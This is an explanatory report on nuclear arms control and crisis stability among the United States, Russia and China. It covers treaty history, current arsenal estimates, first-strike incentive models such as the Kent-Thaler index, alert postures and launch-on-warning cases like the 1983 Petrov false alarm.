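# Arms control and crisis stability when relations between great powers deteriorate

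## What arms control and crisis stability mean, and where they stand

Arms control is military cooperation between states that might fight each other. The United States and the Soviet Union practised it from the 1960s, and the United States and Russia continued it after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. While keeping nuclear weapons aimed at each other, they set up a direct communications link after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, capped their long-range nuclear missiles and inspected each other's bases.

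Friendly states have little need for arms control. As relations between two armed rivals worsen, both gain more from limits and warnings that keep a quarrel from becoming a war, but each grows less willing to agree to them. Some analysts conclude that arms control is possible only when it matters least. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reject that conclusion because states have signed agreements in bad times as well as good. Their main example from a bad time is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The example is not a clear one, because the two countries were still hostile but their hostility had started to ease. Egel and Vaynman themselves write that Soviet leaders had begun to relax their insistence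 on military secrecy in the mid-1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of agreements for the US Congress, also links the faster negotiations of the late 1980s to the approaching end of the Cold War.

### The main terms

The usual definition of arms control comes from the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 included "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, or lower the political and economic costs of preparing for it. Arms control does not require a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw almost all its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps. Arms control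 can also limit weapons without reducing them. Under the 1972 Interim Agreement, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the two sides stopped building new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association.

Governments enter arms control agreements for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, distinguishes between disarmament, stability and advantage as goals. Supporters of disarmament want fewer weapons and less influence for the groups that promote them. Those who seek stability want to restrict the weapons that make attack tempting, and those who seek advantage want terms that restrict the opponent more than their own side. A single treaty can satisfy all three camps, which helps explain how it gets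 enough domestic support.

**Crisis stability** is the condition in which neither side, even in a severe crisis, gains enough by striking first to be tempted to do so. It depends largely on how easily each side can destroy the other's weapons. A large missile in a fixed silo is a good target because the enemy knows where it is. In a crisis, the enemy has a reason to destroy it before it is launched, which gives its owner a reason to launch it early. A missile on a submarine at sea creates far less of this pressure, because an attacker cannot count on finding the submarine. Submarine missiles are therefore well suited to a second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and could be used to retaliate.

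**Arms race stability** is the condition in which neither side has much incentive to build more weapons. Missile defence can upset it. If one state can shoot down some of the missiles its rival would retaliate with, the rival can add missiles to compensate, and the first state may then add interceptors. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty removed much of the reason for this competition by limiting each side to 200 interceptors, later 100. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and Russia has since worked on new delivery systems, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an autonomous underwater craft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), President Vladimir Putin has said that Russia's novel systems are meant to counter US missile defences. His statement is weak evidence of motive because he had an interest in blaming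 Washington, but the order of events fits the theory that missile defence encourages a rival to build weapons.

Strategic stability means crisis stability and arms race stability together, but governments often use the phrase more loosely. When US and Russian officials held talks on strategic stability in 2021, Russia wanted to include non-nuclear weapons and outer space. In November 2026, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised to maintain "strategic stability and international security", but the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) defines neither.

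A **security dilemma** exists when what one state does to defend itself makes another less safe. China's nuclear build-up may be a current example. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese-language sources that after 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and then worried that their small nuclear force might not survive an American strike and get through American missile defences. During the military reforms of 2015–16 they decided how large the force should become, and since 2020 China has built some 320 missile silos in three desert fields. Americans who favour a larger arsenal now point to the Chinese deployments. They want to put more warheads on existing US launchers and return empty launchers to service, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary from the Stockholm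 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Whether this is a security dilemma depends on what China wants. Some US officials and analysts think it is seeking parity with the United States, a means of coercing its neighbours or the ability to fight a limited nuclear war. If they are right, American restraint would do little to slow the build-up, but if Zhang is right, restraint in missile defence and in weapons that threaten China's nuclear forces could matter a good deal. The silos alone do not show which view is correct, since either motive could lead China to build them.

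Some scholars doubt the theory behind these terms. One objection is that weapons do not divide neatly into stabilising and destabilising types, or that governments cannot tell which type a rival is deploying. Another is that nuclear weapons make war between great powers so dangerous that the exact balance of forces hardly matters. On that view, limits on particular missiles would do little to prevent war, because fear of retaliation already deters it.

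### What it means for relations to deteriorate

When relations between great powers deteriorate, several things change, though not necessarily at once. Officials judge the other side's intentions more harshly. In 2023 members of the US House Armed Services Committee called the decision to extend New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, "naive", and argued that Russia "cannot be trusted". The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an analysis of the treaty's end, warns that planners in both countries will now rely more on worst-case assumptions.

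States also expect cooperation to end sooner. A state accepts a limit today partly because it expects its rival to show restraint in later years. If it thinks the arrangement will soon collapse, it has less to lose by cheating or leaving. New START had an initial term of ten years. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended it by five, the most its text allowed, and in September 2025 Putin offered to observe its main limits for one more year.

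The great powers also have fewer contacts with each other. US and Russian officials met twice in 2021 for their Strategic Stability Dialogue and scheduled no further rounds after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. China suspended its strategic talks with the United States in 2024 in response to arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. When talks stop, governments lose a channel of communication as well as a chance to reach an agreement. The Congressional Research Service notes that arms control negotiations were often one of the few channels between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War.

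Leaders may also face pressure at home to punish the other side, even when an agreement still serves their own country. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate not to consider the SALT II treaty, which the two countries had signed that June, although the invasion had not changed the balance of long-range missiles. Both governments still pledged to keep to the treaty's terms. In May 1986, President Ronald Reagan declared that those terms would no longer guide US decisions.

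That episode shows how far the two governments could keep nuclear limits separate from their other disputes. Russia now refuses to do so. When it suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, has rejected "compartmentalization", meaning negotiating on nuclear weapons separately from the rest of the relationship.

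### The agreements since 1972

Most of the agreements below concern strategic weapons, meaning long-range nuclear weapons. These travel on intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, known together as delivery vehicles. The INF Treaty covered shorter-range missiles. The Open Skies Treaty allowed its many members to make observation flights over one another's territory.

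| Agreement | Signed | Ended | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 2002 | The United States withdrew |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | 1977 | Expired; both sides continued to honour it |
| SALT II | 1979 | Never in force | The US Senate never voted on it; the United States dropped informal observance in 1986 |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | 2019 | The United States withdrew, citing a Russian violation |
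| START I | 1991 | 2009 | Expired |
| Open Skies Treaty | 1992 | 2020 for the United States | The United States withdrew, citing Russian violations |
| New START | 2010 | 2026 | Expired; Russia had suspended participation in 2023 |

The right-hand column does not reliably show who was to blame. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted defences against missiles from terrorists and smaller hostile states. It left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia, from 2014 onwards, of developing and testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of its own violations, including placing launchers in Europe that could fire cruise missiles as well as interceptors.

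Expiry dates can also mislead, because a limit can outlast its legal force for some years if both sides still want it. SALT I expired in October 1977, SALT II never entered into force, and START I entered into force only in December 1994. The ABM Treaty still limited defences during those years, but no treaty in force capped the two countries' long-range offensive weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' description of 2026 as the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons is therefore not strictly accurate. For the first nine years of the earlier gap, political promises did much to restrain both sides. Global Zero's *From SALT to START*, a timeline from a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, records that both governments said they would honour SALT I beyond its expiry while they negotiated its successor.

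### New START's limits and the present arsenals

New START entered into force in February 2011, and both countries met its three central limits by the deadline of February 2018. Each side could have no more than:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads;
- 700 deployed delivery vehicles;
- 800 launchers, deployed and non-deployed, a total that included heavy bombers.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty counted every warhead on a deployed missile but counted a heavy bomber as one warhead, even though it could carry 16 to 20. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. The ceiling of 800 kept either side from holding a large reserve of empty launchers for quick expansion. The limits did not cover stored warheads or shorter-range nuclear weapons, so both countries could comply and still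 hold thousands of other warheads. Some of these were available for upload, which means adding stored warheads to missiles or bombers already in service.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives the following estimates of the three largest arsenals in January 2026. The military stockpile is the sum of deployed and stored warheads, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

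| Country | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |

The deployed figures for the United States and Russia exceed the New START limit of 1,550, but this doesn't prove that either country broke the treaty, because Kristensen and Korda include weapons located on bases with operational forces. They therefore count each bomb and cruise missile stored at a bomber base. All the numbers are estimates, and they are harder to check now that the treaty's official declarations have ended. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than the estimate in the table. The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is especially uncertain. It is the most that Kristensen and Korda think likely, and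 they believe China keeps the great majority of its warheads in storage.

As of December 2026, no treaty limits the strategic weapons of the United States or Russia, and none has ever capped China's arsenal. China had about 290 warheads in 2019, less than half its present number, and the US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. That would still be only about a quarter of the current US or Russian stockpile, and Beijing cites this disparity when it refuses to join talks on reductions, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not agree to negotiate limits. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear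 Disarmament?* (2026) that Washington still has no such negotiations under way with Moscow or Beijing.

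## How fear of a first strike makes a crisis dangerous

A government that wants peace may still start a war if it thinks the enemy is about to attack and that it would suffer less by attacking first. The enemy may think the same. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether the two sides' fears can increase each other until one attacks, even if neither has any other reason to.

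Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) illustrates the danger with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave, and the householder would rather let him go. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks this. Either could then fire for fear of being shot, even though the other would only fire out of the same fear.

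If one nuclear power, A, has missiles that another, B, could destroy on the ground, A would do better in a war that it started. B's officials know this and worry that A will attack. A's officials know that B is worried and conclude that B may attack early to protect itself. This gives A a reason to strike even if it does not want a war, and B's officials can reason the same way.

### The threshold for striking first

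Let F be what a war costs a country that strikes first, and S what it costs a country whose enemy strikes first. Peace costs nothing. If a leader puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, waiting has an expected cost of p × S, because the country pays S if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't. Striking costs F whether or not the enemy was going to attack. Striking therefore looks cheaper when p × S is greater than F, which is the same as saying when

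p > F/S.

Suppose a country's loss in a war is 80 if it strikes first (F) and 100 if the enemy does (S). Striking first then makes sense only if the country's leader thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above F/S, or 80 percent. If F falls to 40, the threshold falls to 40 percent, and the leader could decide to strike even while thinking that the enemy will probably not attack. Both countries prefer peace to any war in both cases, but the wider gap between F and S makes the second case more dangerous.

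Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force, called this threshold the "critical risk". *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) derives a more general formula, which gives a separate value to the case in which both sides attack at once and reduces to F/S under the assumptions above. Ellsberg applied it to a proposal to put intermediate-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of the missiles, so they would add little to American retaliation, and therefore little to deterrence, but they would add a good deal to an American first strike. Waiting would become more dangerous for the Soviet Union and striking first would become more attractive for the United States, so both countries' thresholds would fall.

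A low threshold does not by itself produce the spiral of suspicion in the burglar story. Schelling tried to model the spiral and found no gradual build-up between calm and war. He gave each side a chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness or a mistake, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. With a threshold of 0.5, a chance of 0.2 on each side changed nothing, because each government could see that the other had too little reason to strike and so had nothing further to fear. A chance of 0.8 on each side made both attack at once. If only one side's chance was above the threshold, its rival would attack to forestall it, and the first side, knowing this, would attack too.

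Schelling found that mutual fear could build on itself when he dropped the assumption that each side calculates its best move and then acts on it. In his example of an armed householder facing an armed burglar, each is more likely to shoot the more frightened he is, so each man's fear increases the other's. A divided government can behave in much the same way, because rising danger may persuade more of its members to favour attacking. So can a government that responds to danger by demanding less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to act on a false alarm.

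### Where the costs come from

F and S depend largely on how many of the enemy's weapons a first strike would destroy. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each missile silo, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying it. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail and the silo survives is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the attack destroys 96% of the silos on average.

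Whether the attacker gains an advantage depends on how many warheads each missile carries. The table shows the result of an attack on 100 silos when both sides have the same type of missile.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles the attacker uses | Warheads destroyed | Warheads the victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 20 | 960 | 40 |
| One | 200 | 96 | 4 |

If each side has 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece, an attacker still has 800 warheads after its strike. It risks damage from at most 40 warheads if it strikes first (F), and from as many as 800 if it waits and the other side makes the same attack (S). With 100 single-warhead missiles, it cannot carry out this attack, which takes 200 warheads. If it fired all 100, one at each silo, it would destroy about 80 missiles and have none left to face the remaining 20.

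Submarines narrow the gap between attacker and victim. If each side in the ten-warhead case also had 400 warheads at sea, the victim could answer with 440 instead of 40. The attacker would have 1,200, nearly three times as many, but they would not do three times the damage because the later ones would fall on less important targets. Schelling wrote that the US Navy had to look for ways to find Soviet submarines while hoping that no such way existed.

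Larger forces can also make a first strike harder. Schelling imagined single-warhead missiles with an even chance of destroying their target, and a defender who needs 100 missiles to survive an attack. A defender with 200 missiles is safe until the attacker has more than 200. With 400 missiles, the defender is safe until the attacker has more than 800, and with 800, until the attacker has more than 2,400. Equal cuts on both sides could therefore make a disarming attack easier, and cheating would bring a greater advantage when forces are small. Schelling thought the example too simple to justify an arms race, but it gives negotiators a reason to consider which missiles a treaty would remove.

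### The Kent-Thaler index

In RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, and David Thaler turned comparisons of this kind into a single number. Kent's RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), explains how. The two analysts first estimated how much of what each country valued, such as its people and war industries, a nuclear exchange would destroy. They then defined the cost of the war to each side as

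cost = damage to itself + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the enemy),

with damage running from 0 to 1. The 0.3 reflects a judgement that governments care more about escaping harm than about inflicting it, and a user of the method can change it. The index is

(US cost of going first ÷ US cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first ÷ Soviet cost of going second).

The index is the product of the two fractions, each of which is one country's F/S threshold. Suppose the side that strikes first loses half of what it values and destroys 80% of what the enemy values. Its penalty for going first is 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.56, and its penalty for going second would be 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50, or 0.95. Dividing the first penalty by the second gives a threshold of 0.59. If the other side is in the same position, the index is about 0.35. An index of 1 means that neither side gains anything by going first, and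 an index of 0 means that at least one side could avoid any penalty by doing so.

By this measure the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s were fairly stable, since each side had enough protected weapons to make a first strike unrewarding. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that cuts alone might reduce stability, because the types of weapon and the way each side based them mattered more than the totals. A treaty that banned mobile missiles, for example, would remove weapons that are hard for an attacker to find. Kent and his colleagues also noticed, but chose not to stress, that some cheating would raise the index, because a country that knows its rival has hidden extra missiles, but not where they are, has less to gain by attacking.

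Missile defences can make striking first more attractive, because defences that could never stop a full attack might still stop what was left of an enemy's force after a first strike. In a hypothetical case from Kent's memoir, each side can intercept 3,800 missile warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first, the United States has 800 warheads left on land and 3,000 at sea, and Soviet defences can stop all of them. If the United States strikes first, Soviet defences block the attack, and 3,200 of the 7,000 warheads in the Soviet reply get through. Leaving bombers aside, the Soviet Union survives only by starting the war. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences would generally erode stability, and their stability index was lowest when both sides had defences of medium size. Kent recalls showing a chart of the results to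 a senior official of the US missile defence programme, who pointed near the least stable part and said that was where they wanted to be.

Kent himself pointed out limits to the index. He used it to compare sets of forces, so a value of 0.7 does not mean a 30% chance of war. He also treated the forces as only one source of danger in a crisis, and left out stress, false information and misjudgements of the enemy's intentions because he did not think anyone could quantify them. Davis (1989), a RAND colleague, thought these omissions serious and argued in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that leaders might strike out of desperation or fatalism, without anything like a comparison of costs. Multiplying the two fractions also hides differences between the sides. Fractions of 0.9 and 0.4 give the same index as two fractions of 0.6, although in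 the first case one government has a much stronger reason to strike.

### When leaders can back down

In the F/S calculation, a leader can only strike or wait, but real leaders can also give way. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games in which striking first brings an advantage but nobody ever attacks. He identified four conditions that together guarantee this result, and argued that the usual analysis of crisis stability focuses too narrowly on the advantage of striking first.

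Suppose that leaders in the earlier example can also back down, losing 20 in prestige or territory, and that F is 40 and S is 100. Even a successful first strike would then bring twice the loss of giving way. If a concession is sure to end the crisis, a leader who fears attack should concede, however likely the attack would otherwise be. The rival can work this out too, and so has less reason to expect an attack and less reason to launch one. Neither government strikes, even though the advantage of striking first is as large as before.

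The value of F matters again if the enemy might attack despite the concession. If the chance of that is r, the expected loss from giving way is 20 × (1 − r) + 100 × r. With F at 40, this loss exceeds F once r is above 0.25. With F at 80, r would have to be above 0.75. A country with vulnerable forces therefore needs much more confidence that a concession will work before making one. Backing down also fails as a way out if leaders expect it to leave them worse off than a loss of F, perhaps because they think they would lose their country or their lives.

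Unless the attacks are simultaneous, the two sides' chances of striking first cannot add up to more than 1, which limits how far both sides' fears can be justified. If two leaders both have thresholds of 0.8 and both decide to strike, at least one must be overestimating the danger. Any threshold above one-half gives two powers this protection. Three powers need a threshold above two-thirds, because each has two rivals to fear. If all three are equally likely to strike first, each faces a two-in-three chance that somebody else will. A threshold high enough for two powers might therefore not be enough in a crisis among the United States, Russia and China. Leaders do overestimate danger, so they may still strike even when their fears cannot all be justified.

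A first-strike advantage can make a crisis more dangerous even when it is too small to start a war. Because war is costly, there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching text, explains that the advantage of going first shrinks this range, though it rarely outweighs the whole cost of war. This leaves less room for error when two governments are already struggling to agree or misjudge each other's strength.

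### Has a war ever started this way?

No war has clearly begun because each side feared an attack by the other. A state starts a pre-emptive war because it believes an enemy attack is imminent, and a preventive war to counter a more distant threat. An essay from the Carnegie Council calls pre-emption "extremely rare" and cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found only three cases in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

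None of the three wars fits the theory neatly. Germany's war plan in 1914 depended on moving quickly once Russia mobilised, but some German leaders also had a preventive motive: they wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger. China entered the Korean War as American-led forces approached its border, but it was also trying to save an allied government. Israel's attack in 1967 comes closest, because striking first let it destroy most of Egypt's air force on the ground, a huge advantage. But Egypt had also closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, so Israel had a grievance apart from its fear of attack. No nuclear power has ever attacked another to forestall a nuclear strike.

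The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence than it looks against Schelling's theory that fear of a first strike makes a crisis dangerous. There have been few severe crises between nuclear powers, and those powers spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos, which keep the advantage of striking first rather than second small. We would expect peace if Schelling was wrong about the danger, but also if he was right and governments acted to reduce it.

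The United States and the Soviet Union both took the danger of surprise attack seriously, having entered the Second World War after such attacks in 1941. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air. Schelling valued the proposal because it would let the Soviet Union see that no American attack was coming. A secret US paper of October 1958, *Stability a Criterion for Evaluating Inspection and Control Systems*, set out criteria for judging how stable American and Soviet forces were against surprise attack.

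Such documents show that officials planned for the problem, but not that any leader came close to striking because of it. Evidence about leaders' states of mind is harder to find. *Deterrence and the Cold War* (Lebow and Stein 1995), a review of research on deterrence, notes that McGeorge Bundy, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, stressed how unsure leaders were about deterrence and how much they worried about escalation. But it also describes work by Richard Betts, who found that American leaders' memories of nuclear threats differed greatly from the historical record, so leaders' later accounts of what frightened them may also be unreliable.

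### Are retaliatory forces becoming vulnerable again?

If submarines and silos have kept F close to S, the danger could return when an attacker learns to destroy them. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that this is happening. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. States have protected their missiles mainly by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, and by hiding them. In a summary of the argument, Lieber says that more accurate weapons have undermined hardening and that better remote sensing has undermined concealment. Ludvik (2017) notes in *Article Review 88* that the two political scientists had been working on the question for more than a decade, beginning with an article on American nuclear superiority called "The End of MAD?" (mutual assured destruction).

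The silo example shows how much accuracy matters. If each warhead has a 0.5 chance of destroying its silo, an attack with two warheads per silo leaves the victim with 250 of its 1,000 warheads. At 0.8 the victim keeps 40, and at 0.9 only 10. Accuracy doesn't help an attacker against a missile it cannot find, so the argument depends heavily on whether sensors, and AI that searches their data, can locate mobile launchers and submarines.

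Critics have concentrated on the submarines. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. The objection is strong for the United States, because an attacker would have to find nearly all the submarines at about the same time. If ten were at sea and an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each, it would have only about a 35% chance of destroying them all. This holds only if each hunt succeeds or fails independently of the others. A new detection method that worked against one submarine might work against the rest, which would make the odds much worse for the defender.

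Others doubt that partial vulnerability matters much. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), a chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an "optimistic" school whose members think even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. In the terms used above, they think F stays high even when a first strike destroys most of the enemy's weapons. Forty surviving warheads could destroy forty cities, and few leaders would consider that a success. The optimists are probably right about a leader choosing between a first strike and peace, but they are less convincing about one who believes war is coming anyway, because that leader is comparing the prospect of facing 40 warheads with that of facing 800.

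Countries with small arsenals have more reason to fear a first strike than the United States does. According to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, some analysts believe that smaller nuclear states have a reason to "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before they lose the ability to retaliate. China's recent silo construction, as Zhang explains it, is consistent with a fear of losing that ability. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of China's roughly 320 new silos would need about 640, more than a third of all the warheads the United States now deploys. If it did not know which silos held missiles, it would have to aim at the empty ones too.

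Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. The F/S calculation counts against that advice, because improving America's ability to destroy Chinese or Russian missiles would make waiting more dangerous for those countries and striking first less dangerous for the United States. Both sides' thresholds for striking first would fall. But the same weapons might save American lives if a war began for some other reason, and the fear that the United States might use them could help protect its allies. Kent accepted that these aims conflict. Any force that can greatly limit damage to its own country by striking first will lower his index, and he wanted governments to weigh that loss openly when they chose their weapons and negotiating positions.

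## How military postures change when relations worsen

Building a submarine takes years, but a government can send its existing submarines to sea within days. It can also load its bombers, move missiles closer to an enemy or order crews to fire on warning of an attack. These are changes of posture, meaning how a state deploys its forces, how ready they are and what orders govern their use. They can quickly change how severe a crisis must become before striking first looks better than waiting. A government usually has a defensive reason for these changes, but its opponent sees only the forces and has to guess the reason.

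### Raised alert

Forces on higher alert can fight sooner. Submarines leave port, bombers take on weapons, and mobile missiles leave their garrisons to hide. The United States grades its readiness on a scale called DEFCON, from 5 in peacetime to 1 when nuclear war is imminent. Raising the alert can show resolve, and it also protects weapons, because an enemy gains less by bombing an airfield after the bombers have scattered.

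Many of the moves a state makes to protect its nuclear forces are also moves an attacker would make just before a first strike. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes how Russia might disperse its mobile missiles out of fear for their survival, and how Washington might conclude that Moscow was about to use them. Chinese dispersal could cause the same misreading. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but foreign officials are sceptical of the pledge.

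The United States raised its alert level during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Richard Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone if the United States would not join it in sending forces. That night Nixon's advisers, meeting without him, put US forces worldwide on DEFCON 3. The Soviet Union sent no combat troops, and the next day it accepted a United Nations force that excluded both superpowers.

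During its alert of October 1973, the United States was also pressing Israel to stop fighting. That pressure gave Moscow much of what it wanted, so the alert may not explain why the Soviet Union sent no troops. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concluded that Brezhnev had not intended to send any. If so, the alert had nothing to deter. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's meetings, recalled that the leaders were baffled by the alert and chose not to answer it. Had they raised their own alert, each side would have had more reason to fear the other.

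In November 1983 NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising American readiness in response.

Historians disagree about how dangerous the 1983 war scare over NATO's Able Archer exercise was. In 1990 the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and Nate Jones, who published many of the declassified documents, also takes the danger seriously. Simon Miles, drawing on Warsaw Pact archives, argued in 2020 that the war scare is largely a myth, because Soviet-bloc intelligence services followed the exercise and knew it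 was an exercise. There is fairly good evidence that some Soviet aircraft went on alert, but much less that Soviet leaders expected an attack, and that evidence depends heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. Miles's case is strong but not conclusive, because many Soviet military records are still closed.

The United States still holds a nuclear exercise every year. When the October 2026 exercise began, the US command said the exercise was not a reaction to any country or current event, as Галкин reports in *Пентагон начал учения стратегических ядерных сил*. Such an announcement gives foreign analysts an innocent explanation for what they see, but a state preparing a real attack could announce the same thing.

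### Launch on warning

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Both countries keep the option to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. This option makes silos less tempting targets, because an attacker might hit only empty ones. But a leader would have minutes to decide, and nobody can call back a missile after launch.

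The decision depends on how likely it is that an alarm is real. Suppose a sensor detects a real attack 99% of the time and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days. If p is the chance of an attack that day before the alarm sounds, the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.99 × p) ÷ (0.99 × p + 0.001 × (1 − p)).

A warning sensor might detect 99% of attacks and give a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. In calm times, the chance of an attack on a given day might be 1 in 10,000. A million such days would bring 99 detected attacks and about 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would have a 9% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, the daily chance of an attack might be 1 in 100. A million days would then bring 9,900 detected attacks and 990 false alarms, so an alarm would have a 91% chance of being real. A leader who would strike only if the chance of attack was above 80% would therefore wait after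 an alarm in calm times but launch after one in a crisis, even though the sensor is equally reliable in both.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites falsely reported the launch of one American missile and then of four more, because sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered their sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to station new missiles in Western Europe. A Soviet officer therefore had reason to think an American attack much more likely than in calmer years.

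With p at 1 in 100 and the sensor described above, Petrov should have put the chance that the alarm was real at 0.91. But his satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, which makes a large difference to the estimate. If the system gave a false alarm on 1% of days instead of 0.1%, the chance falls to 0.50. Petrov later put the odds at about fifty-fifty, but the match is a coincidence because the numbers here are invented. He also reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles.

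Soviet ground radars detected nothing, which was further evidence of a mistake. If a second sensor with the original 99% and 0.1% figures detects nothing, the probability of an attack falls from 0.91 to about 0.09. This holds only if the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons and the missiles have had time to come into the second sensor's view. Launch on warning leaves little time to wait for that. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and officers above him might have caught the error, so his decision may not have been the only thing that prevented a war.

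China may be moving towards launch on warning. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) judged that China was developing the necessary technology and would probably adopt the posture temporarily during a crisis rather than maintain it every day. An alarm would also look most believable during a crisis. China has since built the roughly 320 silos described earlier, and the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese forces estimated that more than 100 of them held missiles. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that China is also producing more warheads for future delivery systems.

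Commercial satellite pictures show China's missile silos, but the figure for how many hold missiles is an American estimate. China has not announced a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack. Such a policy would fit its no-first-use pledge only if the warning was correct, because a launch after a false alarm would mean China had unintentionally struck first.

### Shorter-range missiles closer to the opponent

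Until 2019 the INF Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, although Washington accused Moscow of breaking the ban by fielding a new cruise missile. Governments want such missiles to reassure allies and to threaten targets they could otherwise reach only with aircraft, ships or intercontinental missiles. An opponent, however, sees them as weapons that may reach its command posts with little warning.

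The main American system is Typhon, a truck-mounted launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles and SM-6 interceptors. The US Army took it to the northern Philippines in 2024. China asked for its withdrawal, but the Philippine government refused, according to *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm* (Gomez, 2026). In May 2026, American soldiers fired a Tomahawk from Typhon during an exercise there (Chavez, *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*, 2026).

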